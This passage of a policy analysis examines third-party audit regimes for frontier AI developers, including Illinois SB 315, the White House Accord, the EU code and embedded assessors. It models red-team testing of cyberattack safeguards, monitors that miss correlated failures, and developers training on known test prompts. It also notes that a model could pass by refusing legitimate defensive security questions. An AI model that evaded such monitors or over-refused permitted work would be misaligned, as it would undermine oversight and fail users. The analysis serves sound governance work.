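| PCI DSS version 4 | Listed controls and tests, and the evidence needed for any alternative | How a company meets the objective, and how the auditor tests an alternative | The company must prove that it installed the listed control or that its own protects as well | Box-ticking, because most companies still use the list and many neglect controls between audits |
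| Safety cases | The duty to make the case, and some minimum protections | Which dangers matter, how to control them and how to argue that they are under control | The operator must convince whoever approves the case | Corner-cutting by reviewers, which lets the case become paperwork |
| Digital Services Act audits | Yearly timing, reasonable assurance, verdict labels and publication | Many benchmarks, the depth of testing and the choice of auditor | The auditor must have enough evidence for each conclusion, often measured against the platform's own benchmark | Opinion shopping, because auditors treat the same duty differently and the platform chooses among them |

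## Judging the frontier AI audit rules of 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. There are also several looser arrangements: a voluntary accord with the White House, a European code of practice, certificates from private standards bodies, and outside assessors who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each of these, including the Illinois law, specifies some parts of an audit and leaves others open, and the open parts are a good guide to how it will fail.

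### What the Illinois law fixes

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audit.

The audit applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded company with nothing to sell yet could therefore train a larger model than any of theirs without having to be audited.

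Section 10(d) requires a developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

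Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kind of information the auditor used

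The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These make good fixed rules because they cost little to follow and will not go out of date as models improve. Readers can also compare the auditor's methods with its conclusion. The ban on payment by result is less effective, because a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire a different auditor next year.

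### What it leaves open

Much of the remaining wording allows more than one reading. The readings below are invented, but an auditor or developer could argue for any of them.

| Wording in section 10(d) | A demanding reading | A lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "annually retain" | Complete an audit of the whole year, every year | Sign a contract every year, with no date for the report |
| "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Follow the accountants' rulebook and also test the models | Use any recognised method |
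| "demonstrated competence" | The lead auditor has tested frontier models | The firm has employed or hired someone who knows about them |
| "financial interest" | No shares, consulting or other business between the two | No shares |
| "all materials reasonably necessary" | Documents, test records, the models themselves and interviews with staff | Documents |
| "substantially complied" | No important safeguard failed | The developer did most of what it promised |

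The Act also does not set a level of assurance, whereas the EU requires reasonable assurance for audits of online platforms. An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer complied, which suggests a positive conclusion, but the Act does not specify how much work the auditor must do to support it.

The secrecy rules make the auditor's work hard to check later. A developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove anything from the building. This protects model weights and dangerous test results, but an auditor without copies cannot show an inspector what it saw. The Act requires the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but sets no such requirement for the evidence behind the report.

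State officials may see little more than the public does. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the report and can make the same kinds of redactions if officials ask for access. The developer must normally describe what it removed and why, but officials have no simple way to check the explanation.

The Act creates no register of auditors, no inspection of their work and no rule on changing auditors. Its penalties apply only to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General could argue that a careless audit does not count as an audit, but the developer would pay the fine. In the earlier example, where an auditor saved $600,000 by doing token work, the Act would not increase what the auditor stands to lose.

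The fines are small for developers too. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The fine alone would not give such a company enough reason to run its promised tests if skipping them could gain it a week's sales.

California has a register of AI auditors, which Illinois lacks. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits, and SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones. Several large developers have their headquarters in California, so some Illinois audits may need an auditor registered in California. The register identifies who may conduct audits, but someone still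 has to check the quality of their audits.

### Do generally accepted standards exist?

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which represent technology companies, object that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI. This matters because a developer can be fined for failing to get a proper audit, so it needs some way to know what counts as one. NYU Stern and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, have defended the law.

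The trade groups are right about the technical work. An auditor can look up how to check an approval record, but nobody has settled how many attempted attacks are enough to show that a safeguard works. As Krywko points out, AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The objection is weaker for the rest of the audit. ISAE 3000 already covers independence, evidence and reporting, and American accountants have separate rules for checking whether a company has complied with a law. But the Act's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is unhelpful, because to an American accountant it usually means the rules for auditing financial accounts, which are the wrong rules for this job.

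A year remains to fill the gaps, but the Act does not appoint anyone to fill them. The developers may do it themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the industry body planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would test advanced models before release. An Illinois auditor could reasonably treat whatever these groups agree on as "best practices".

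Industry bodies can write demanding standards, as the card companies did with PCI DSS. But that standard mainly binds the businesses that accept cards, and the card companies want those businesses to prevent fraud. Frontier AI developers would be writing the rules for their own audits.

Illinois was probably still right not to wait. The first audits of online platforms were uneven, but outsiders could compare the reports and see where auditors disagreed. Outsiders could do the same with the first Illinois reports. Until someone settles the standard, though, a favourable report will be weak evidence that a developer is managing its risks well.

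### A framework the developer can rewrite

Much of an Illinois audit will measure the developer against its own framework. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models used inside the company. The developer has to describe its approach to each. An auditor can object if a topic is missing, but has little basis for objecting that a threshold is too high, because the Act sets no threshold of its own.

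The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

Anthropic has already made a change of this kind. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

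Suppose another developer makes the same change at the end of February 2028, in the first year of Illinois audits. In January, a safeguard against hacking fails its test, and the developer keeps training the model anyway. In April, the same thing happens with another model. If the auditor judges each decision against the framework in force at the time, only the January decision is a breach. If the auditor judges the whole year against the December version, neither decision is a breach. The Act does not specify which version to use.

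Even if the auditor handles this correctly, the results will mislead anyone who compares one year with the next. The 2028 report will contain a breach and the 2029 report may contain none, even though the developer's behavior hasn't changed.

Developers need to be able to revise their frameworks, since a policy written in 2023 could not anticipate everything that models can do now. But Illinois can fine a developer for breaking a strict promise and not for making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Under this law, the main check on a change is that customers, journalists and legislators can read the published justification and object.

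### Two auditors, one developer, opposite conclusions

Disagreement is likely even when the framework stays the same. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can give expert help with a cyberattack before releasing it, and to release the model only if it scores below 20% or tested safeguards are in place.

In 2028, the developer releases eight models. The framework requires five steps for each, including the test and a senior manager's approval, which makes 40 steps in total. The developer completes 39 of them on time.

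The exception is a coding model released in June. The team had changed the model only slightly since the previous version, so it relied on that version's score of 12%. It finished testing the new model 12 days after the release. The new model scored 17%, still under the limit.

Two independent auditors examine the same records. Auditor A, who trained as an accountant, finds that the developer completed 97.5% of the steps on time. The developer noticed the late test without prompting and fixed the problem within two weeks, and the model turned out to be under the limit. A concludes that the developer substantially complied and that one late step is not a material deviation, so the Act does not require the report to mention it.

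Auditor B has spent years testing models. B thinks the test matters more than the other steps, because a manager's approval means little when there is no score to approve. The public used an untested model for 12 days, and the developer released it without knowing that it had become better at hacking. The score could as easily have been 22%. B concludes that the developer did not substantially comply.

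Both conclusions are defensible. Lawyers generally use "substantial compliance" to mean meeting the essential requirements despite minor faults. A thinks the date of the test is a minor fault, while B thinks a test before release was the essential requirement. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", and ISAE 3000 leaves such questions to the auditor's judgement. More access would not settle the disagreement either, because both auditors saw everything.

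A third auditor might never face the question. If it examined three of the eight releases, chosen at random, it would have a 63% chance of leaving out the June model.

The public would learn a lot from seeing both reports, but the developer needs to hire only one auditor. If it hires A, readers may never hear about the late test. If it hires B, it can switch to A the next year without explaining why. As in the earlier calculation, the developer gains from being able to choose between opinions, even though both auditors are honest.

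### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is two pages long and specifies far less than the Illinois law. Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The gaps are still real, and the proposed remedies, such as disclosing business ties and having outsiders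 review the auditor's work, are standard in accountancy.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. In the earlier example, a careless auditor could charge $300,000, far less than thorough work costs, and still make a good profit. A company that only needs to say it has an auditor has little reason to pay more.

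Under the dates set on 3 December, the companies will hire auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due. An auditor hired that early may be asked to help write the standards, and would then be auditing its own work.

The description of the auditor's job has also changed. The Accord calls for someone to assess whether the company's controls work, but the White House statement refers to hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Assessing a control requires reaching a conclusion about it, but an auditor could monitor a model for years without stating one. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

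The Jerusalem Post's report does not name any auditor hired by the six companies. Because an "evaluator" is enough, Anthropic and OpenAI might count the outside assessors they already have.

President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and the anger of the White House. That risk may seriously deter a company with government contracts, but it is hard to predict.

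The Accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Oddly, the federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the state's compulsory audit leaves out.

### The European code of practice

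The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them one way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders test their most capable models for "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security. The company must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

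A company can skip the outside tests only if its new model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days.

These exceptions make sense when there are few evaluators, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply. The team that released the June coding model believed it was much like the previous version, and could have argued for skipping an outside test on that basis.

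The Code does more than Illinois to discourage opinion shopping, because a company has to explain its choice of evaluators to the European Commission's AI Office. The company also has to give the office any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, though the public might not see them.

An outside evaluation under the Code tests a model, while an Illinois audit examines a company. The evaluators could find that the coding model scores 17% without learning that the developer tested it late, and the Illinois auditor could discover the late test without running the model. A developer covered by both would be harder to misjudge than one covered by only one of them, as long as someone reads the two reports together.

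### Certificates for companies and for agents

Some developers also hold a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Desai's firm, Schellman, issued the certificate.

The certified company decides which products and departments the certificate covers. It also decides which of the standard's controls apply to it, and must justify any it leaves out. The certifier checks these choices, but a customer who sees only the certificate may not know what they were.

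ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on general rules for certifiers that bar a firm from certifying a management system it has just helped to design. The White House Accord has nothing comparable. But even a better certifier applies the same criteria, which do not cover how the model behaves.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company behind it (AIUC) and the American accountants' institute (AICPA) have begun to offer it together with a SOC 2 examination. Desai welcomes the combination because it adds quarterly technical tests of the agent. Schellman also sells services of this kind.

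Quarterly testing could help with lists that go out of date. The ageing list in the earlier example covered only 49% of important failures after a year, but it would still cover 77% after three months. The benefit depends on adding new tests each quarter, because repeating the old ones would show whether the agent had changed but would not reveal a danger the list never included.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

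Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

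An assessor who is there all year can notice things an annual audit would miss. The developer cannot schedule the visit for the month after it fixes a fault, and the assessor can learn from ordinary conversations which tests the staff distrust. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thought an auditor needed this access to people more than anything else.

Anthropic's comparison overlooks that a bank examiner works for the government, and that the bank can neither choose the examiner nor end the arrangement. Even so, a 2009 review led by David Beim found that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were too deferential to the banks they supervised. An assessor whose access depends on the developer's goodwill has more reason to defer. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

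Even a narrow redaction can change what a reader concludes. Suppose an assessor writes that a model passed all 40 safety tests with its public tools but failed six when it could use an internal tool. If the developer removes the second half because the internal tool is confidential, everything left in the report is true, but the model appears to have a perfect record. Delaying the report can help the developer almost as much. If a report on a model released in June appears in September, most customers may already have moved to a newer model.

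METR works inside both companies, so its staff can compare how each handles the same danger. But if they overlook something at one company, they may well overlook it at the other. Two favourable reports from METR would therefore be weaker evidence than two from assessors who use different methods.

Either arrangement is an audit if the assessors state a conclusion that others can rely on, such as whether the company followed its framework, but not if they only publish research on what they found interesting.

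### The arrangements compared

The last column shows the failure that each arrangement seems most likely to produce, though most of them could produce all three.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Failure it most invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028, no financial interest, no payment by result, report contents and a signature | The auditing standard, competence, "substantially complied", and most of the framework's content | Opinion shopping, because the developer chooses the auditor and writes many of the criteria, and corner-cutting, because nobody inspects the auditor |
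| White House Accord | A date for hiring an auditor, and reports to a board committee | Who qualifies, independence, scope, criteria and when the work must finish | Opinion shopping over almost every part of the audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests for systemic risks, evaluators' qualifications and an explanation of the company's choice | Whether a new model is similar enough to skip the tests, and how much access is enough | Choosing a favourable scope, by treating a new model as similar to an old one |
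| ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for the management system and for certifiers | Which products the certificate covers, and how the models behave | Box-ticking |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Listed requirements for agents, and quarterly retesting | Dangers outside the list, and how the developer manages the underlying model | Box-ticking, unless the tests change |
| Embedded assessors | Continuing access, and a right to publish | Scope, criteria, redactions and whether the assessor reaches an overall conclusion | Deference to the developer, which can lead to corner-cutting |

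## Writing and revising a frontier AI audit requirement

Suppose a regulator wants every developer to have working safeguards against the use of a model in cyberattacks before releasing it. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations with software, and having staff close abusive accounts. A drafter could write this requirement in at least three ways.

### One requirement, three drafts

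The rigid draft is "Before release, the model must refuse at least 99% of the 500 prompts in the annex." The flexible draft is "Before release, the developer must have adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks."

The layered draft is longer:

1. **Outcome.** The safeguards must keep the released model from giving serious help with a cyberattack, even to people who try to get around them. "Serious help" means help that lets someone complete an attack they could not complete with public tools alone.
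2. **Access.** The auditor may test the version the public will get, with its safeguards on and off, see all earlier test results and interview staff. The developer may not see, keep or train on the auditor's prompts.
3. **Effort.** The auditor must make at least 500 attempts of its own design, covering at least 100 different tasks and every tool the model can use.
4. **Methods.** The auditor chooses the methods and writes them down before seeing any results. It may add tests if it finds a problem.
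5. **Reasons.** The auditor must state whether the safeguards achieve the outcome, explain every attempt that got past them, and list anything it could not test.
6. **Consequence.** If the auditor cannot conclude that the safeguards work, the developer may offer the model only to customers it has vetted.

Several of these clauses follow Brundage and colleagues, who want developers to promise not to view or train on an auditor's tests and want auditors to set their measures of success in advance. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason. The last clause gives the developer a fallback, as the payment-card standard does.

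Suppose a model refuses 496 of the 500 prompts in the annex, or 99.2%. An outside team then writes 500 new requests, and the model helps with 40 of them, or 8%. Under the rigid draft, the model passes and nobody has to write the new requests. Under the flexible draft, the result depends on whether the auditor looks beyond the annex and what it considers adequate. Under the layered draft, the auditor must discover the 8% rate and explain it.

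| Problem | Rigid draft | Flexible draft | Layered draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model on known prompts | The model passes | The auditor may or may not notice | New prompts expose the problem |
| The developer hires a lenient auditor | The auditor has little room to be lenient | The auditor can call almost anything adequate | The auditor can still be lenient, but must explain each failure in writing |
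| The auditor skips the work | Missing results prove it | An inspector can seldom prove it | An inspector can easily prove it below the minimum, but less easily above it |
| The model gets a new tool | Nobody tests the tool until the annex changes | The auditor tests it if the auditor thinks of it | The auditor must test it |

The layered draft costs the most, and a busy auditor may stop at exactly 500 attempts. It also doesn't say how many failures are too many, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model that helps with 2% of requests passes. A drafter could add a limit, but would then have to keep it up to date.

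A model could also pass the rigid draft by refusing almost every question about computer security, including those from people defending a hospital's network. The layered draft has the same gap unless the drafter requires the auditor to report how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

### What 500 attempts can show

Brown noted that auditors have not settled how many responses are enough for a sample. Statistics can give a partial answer. If a model's safeguards fail in 0.6% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 independent attempts is about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 500 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

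This result applies only to prompts like those the auditor tested. If the auditor tried only requests in English, the result is weak evidence about requests in Korean. Fixed prompts are worse, because the developer can prepare for them.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor chooses 50 tasks and words each one ten ways. If the model treats all ten wordings alike, the auditor has learned about as much as it would from 50 attempts, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The layered draft therefore sets a minimum number of tasks as well as attempts.

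A 99% pass mark on 500 prompts allows five failures, and a model with exactly five could have a true failure rate of about 2%. The pass mark also gives every failure the same weight, so a model could pass while failing the five most dangerous prompts in the annex.

Even a low failure rate may be too high. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one success can do and whether the developer would notice the other 99 attempts. The auditor can't determine either from a count of refusals, so they have to look at the monitoring as well.

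Keeping the prompts secret from the developer is hard because an auditor who tests a model over the internet normally sends its prompts to the developer's computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. Hardware checks and limits on what each side could read kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model's inner workings hidden from AVERI. The arrangement still depended partly on trusting Google. Brundage and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of putting distinctive marker text in the test set. If a later model can reproduce the text, its developer has probably trained it on the tests.

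### Matching the claim to the work

The claim "The developer followed its release policy" takes more evidence than "We found no failures in three weeks." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that set out how much access and work each kind of claim needs. They also made the cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Rough cost | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
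|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing one system, mostly by sending it questions | $300,000–$600,000 | Testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Differences between the company's documents and what its staff do |
| AAL-2 | Months of work with deeper access, internal records and interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Systems the company never disclosed, and sophisticated fraud |
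| AAL-3 | Several years of continuing access to all models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating | Several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it is trying to evade it | Entirely new ways to cheat, and hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |

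They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The layered draft needs roughly AAL-2, because the auditor must compare the tested version with the released one and see the developer's own results. An auditor who did only AAL-1 work could not support the conclusion the draft requires. Under the flexible draft, the same auditor could call the safeguards "adequate", and readers would not know how little the auditor had checked.

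An assurance level describes the audit, not the model. A developer could advertise that it had "achieved AAL-3" even if the AAL-3 audit found that its model was dangerous. The standard should therefore require developers to state the level and the conclusion in the same sentence whenever they cite the audit.

### Checking a safety case

At AAL-2, auditors also check most or all of the developer's safety case, if it has one. In a safety case for the cyberattack safeguards, the developer might claim that the model refuses most dangerous requests, that a monitor catches most of those it answers, and that staff close the accounts before anyone gets serious help. The auditor has to test each claim and check whether the claims together support the conclusion.

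The model that helped with 40 of 500 new requests also has a monitor, which the developer says misses only 10% of dangerous answers. The developer concludes that both safeguards should fail on only 0.8% of requests, but this assumes the monitor works equally well on the requests that got past the model. When the auditor runs those 40 answers through the monitor, it catches 12 and misses 28. The combined failure rate is 5.6%, seven times what the developer claimed, because the same requests tend to defeat both safeguards.

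In an older, simpler kind of safety case, the developer argues that its model is too weak to cause the harm. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this argument no longer holds once models cross higher capability thresholds. The developer must then rely on its safeguards, which take more work to audit and can fail when someone finds a new way around them.

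The auditor should not accept a safety case as a substitute for making its own 500 attempts. In the Nimrod case, the adviser signed off without reading the reports. The layered draft makes that kind of sign-off harder because the auditor has to produce evidence that did not come from the developer.

### Terms that protect the auditor

The access and independence clauses need more detail than one paragraph can hold. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside developers. The signatories want assessors to have the access of highly privileged employees, editorial control over their reports, and funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering. They also want developers to let assessors say publicly where they disagree with each other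 or with company staff.

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), it requires at least open-ended access to question the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. The evaluator must have enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the result. A drafter could refer to AEF-1 for these terms and avoid negotiating them in every contract.

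The conflict-of-interest terms need revision first. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a question from the AEF-1 checklist asking whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In one assessment of Anthropic, the recorded answer was "No" even though an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

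AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor's control. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to remain an assessor. As Bak-Coleman notes, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

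These gaps do not show that any assessment was biased, but they are easy to close. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. An AI standard could ask auditors about the same period and about any job offers or discussions. It could require them to disclose all these ties but bar only those with serious ones, since barring everyone with a tie in the past four years would leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

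Disclosure forms do not remove an auditor's fear of losing access to the next model. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found a similar dependence. Researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control the computers, funding or model access it relied on were at most partly independent. For auditors, the remedy is to legally require the developer to provide access until the audit ends, so that it cannot withdraw access when the results look bad.

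*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that access agreements cover access rights, security, independence and legal protection, but warns that the parties may not be able to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need. The standard could therefore name an arbitrator who must settle access disputes within a few days, so that a developer can't win one by delaying until after the release.

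### How often to repeat an audit

An auditor with good terms can do thorough work but may still choose not to. In the earlier example, thorough work cost less than token work only when the chance of a penalty exceeded 12%. Suppose an inspector has a second team repeat one audit in ten, and the team catches four in five of the inadequate audits it repeats. An auditor that does inadequate work then has an 8% chance of being caught, which is too low. Repeating one audit in six raises that chance to about 13%.

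If the second team could prove only 70% of the shortfalls, repeating one audit in six would again fall below the 12% threshold. The minimum effort and written reasons in the layered draft make shortfalls easier to prove, because they give the inspector something definite to check. If the auditor also fears losing the client, the threshold rises to 18%, and the inspector would have to repeat about one audit in four.

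If six developers are each audited once a year, repeating one in six audits means one repeat a year. After all six are finished, the inspector should randomly choose which one to repeat, so that no auditor knows in advance whether their audit will be selected.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write the auditing standards, subject to a government's final approval. It would also accredit auditors, inspect their audits, fine them and revoke their credentials. A private body could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. It could also measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The PCAOB's record shows that such a body can find bad audits for years without stopping them, so the drafter should specify in advance what happens to an auditor who fails an inspection.

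Until a legislature creates the body, investors and insurers could pay for reviews of published audits. Reviewers could check whether an auditor explained its methods, but they could not repeat the audit without the developer's permission.

### Who should write the testing methods

Someone has to decide whether 500 attempts will still be enough next year. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a permanent board should do this, because static standards for AI go out of date quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and make images. AutoGPT, an early 2023 program that combined several copies of a model to carry out multi-step plans, gave text models a use that earlier audits had not tested for.

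They even call creating auditing standards harmful when it produces many inconsistent documents that nobody follows. This is too strong as a general claim, since the accountants' rulebook has lasted for over a decade, and a board would have to publish standards too. But it is a good argument against putting test lists in a text that no one is responsible for revising. They also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models, because some faults are hard to find in the finished product.

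Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, propose that formal international standards bodies, such as ISO, handle well-established "trailing-edge" matters, while newer and quicker partners write the "leading-edge" technical details. The 50 people they interviewed about standards for bias in language models respected the formal bodies for their procedures and broad membership, but thought these bodies struggled with the speed of AI and with disputed values.

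For the cyberattack requirement, a formal body could write the rules on independence, record-keeping and the form of the report. A government testing institute or a specialist board could set the minimum number of attempts and describe good test design. The formal rules would have to name that institute or board. If they referred only to "best practices", a developer could pick the easiest guidance available, a kind of forum shopping that Roberts and Ziosi warn about.

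### Licensed private verifiers

Under another proposal, the government would set an acceptable level of risk and license several private organisations to check whether developers stay below it. American legislators call these independent verification organisations. Brown reports that in April 2026 Virginia's legislature ordered a study, due on 1 November, of whether they would work. The approach is attractive because the government does not need to know the best way to test a safeguard. Each verifier can develop its own methods, and good methods can spread.

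The main objection is that developers could choose whichever verifier has the most lenient standard. Suppose the law requires a "low" risk of serious help. One verifier allows safeguards to fail in 1% of tests, another allows 3%, and a third allows 10%. A developer whose safeguards fail in 8% of tests will choose the third and pass.

Repeating the audit would not catch this. A second team using the same verifier's standard would also measure 8% and pass the model, because the first team accurately applied a lenient standard. The regulator has to compare the verifiers' standards. It could give every verifier the same model with known faults and publish the results, or suspend the licence of a verifier that passes models the others fail.

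The government could also set a common minimum, such as a 3% limit measured with a shared testing method. But each common rule leaves verifiers less free to use different methods, which was the reason for having several verifiers. A reasonable approach is to fix the limit and let verifiers compete on how well they find failures.

If developers pay verifiers directly, lenient verifiers will get the most work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a separate design problem, including how to collect and distribute the money.

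Some versions of the proposal would also give developers who pass verification protection from lawsuits, which makes a lenient verifier much more valuable to them. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A drafter who wants verification soon should leave out legal protection until inspections show that the verifiers are strict.

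### Capture, cost and scarce staff

An oversight body can come to serve the industry it oversees. Developers know the most about their systems, may fund the body, and can offer its staff better jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". A body that depended on those members would find it hard to require an assessment they thought inappropriate.

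Funding proposals have the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool money for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. This would be quick to set up and would keep assessors from depending on a single client, but they would all still depend on the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. A levy set by law would protect either arrangement better than donations, because developers could not stop paying after a bad report.

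Brundage and colleagues would also give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a large share of the board's seats, and let several governments appoint and remove members. A developer would then have to influence more people, with different interests, to get its way, though capture would still be possible.

The strength of the cost objection depends on how often the law requires a full audit. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, one AAL-2 audit at $1 million costs 0.2% of revenue. If the developer releases ten models a year and needs a full audit for each, the cost rises to 2%.

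Staff would run out before money. If a full audit takes eight people three months, it requires two person-years of work. Auditing six developers once a year would take 12 person-years, and repeating one audit would add two more. If each developer also needed a full audit for each of ten releases, the total would be at least 120 person-years, more than the 100 qualified people in the earlier example could supply.

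Auditors should examine the company fully once a year and test only what has changed at each release. If each release takes four people two weeks to test, testing 60 releases adds about nine person-years. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors at different levels and training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills. People without accreditation could run tests under supervision.

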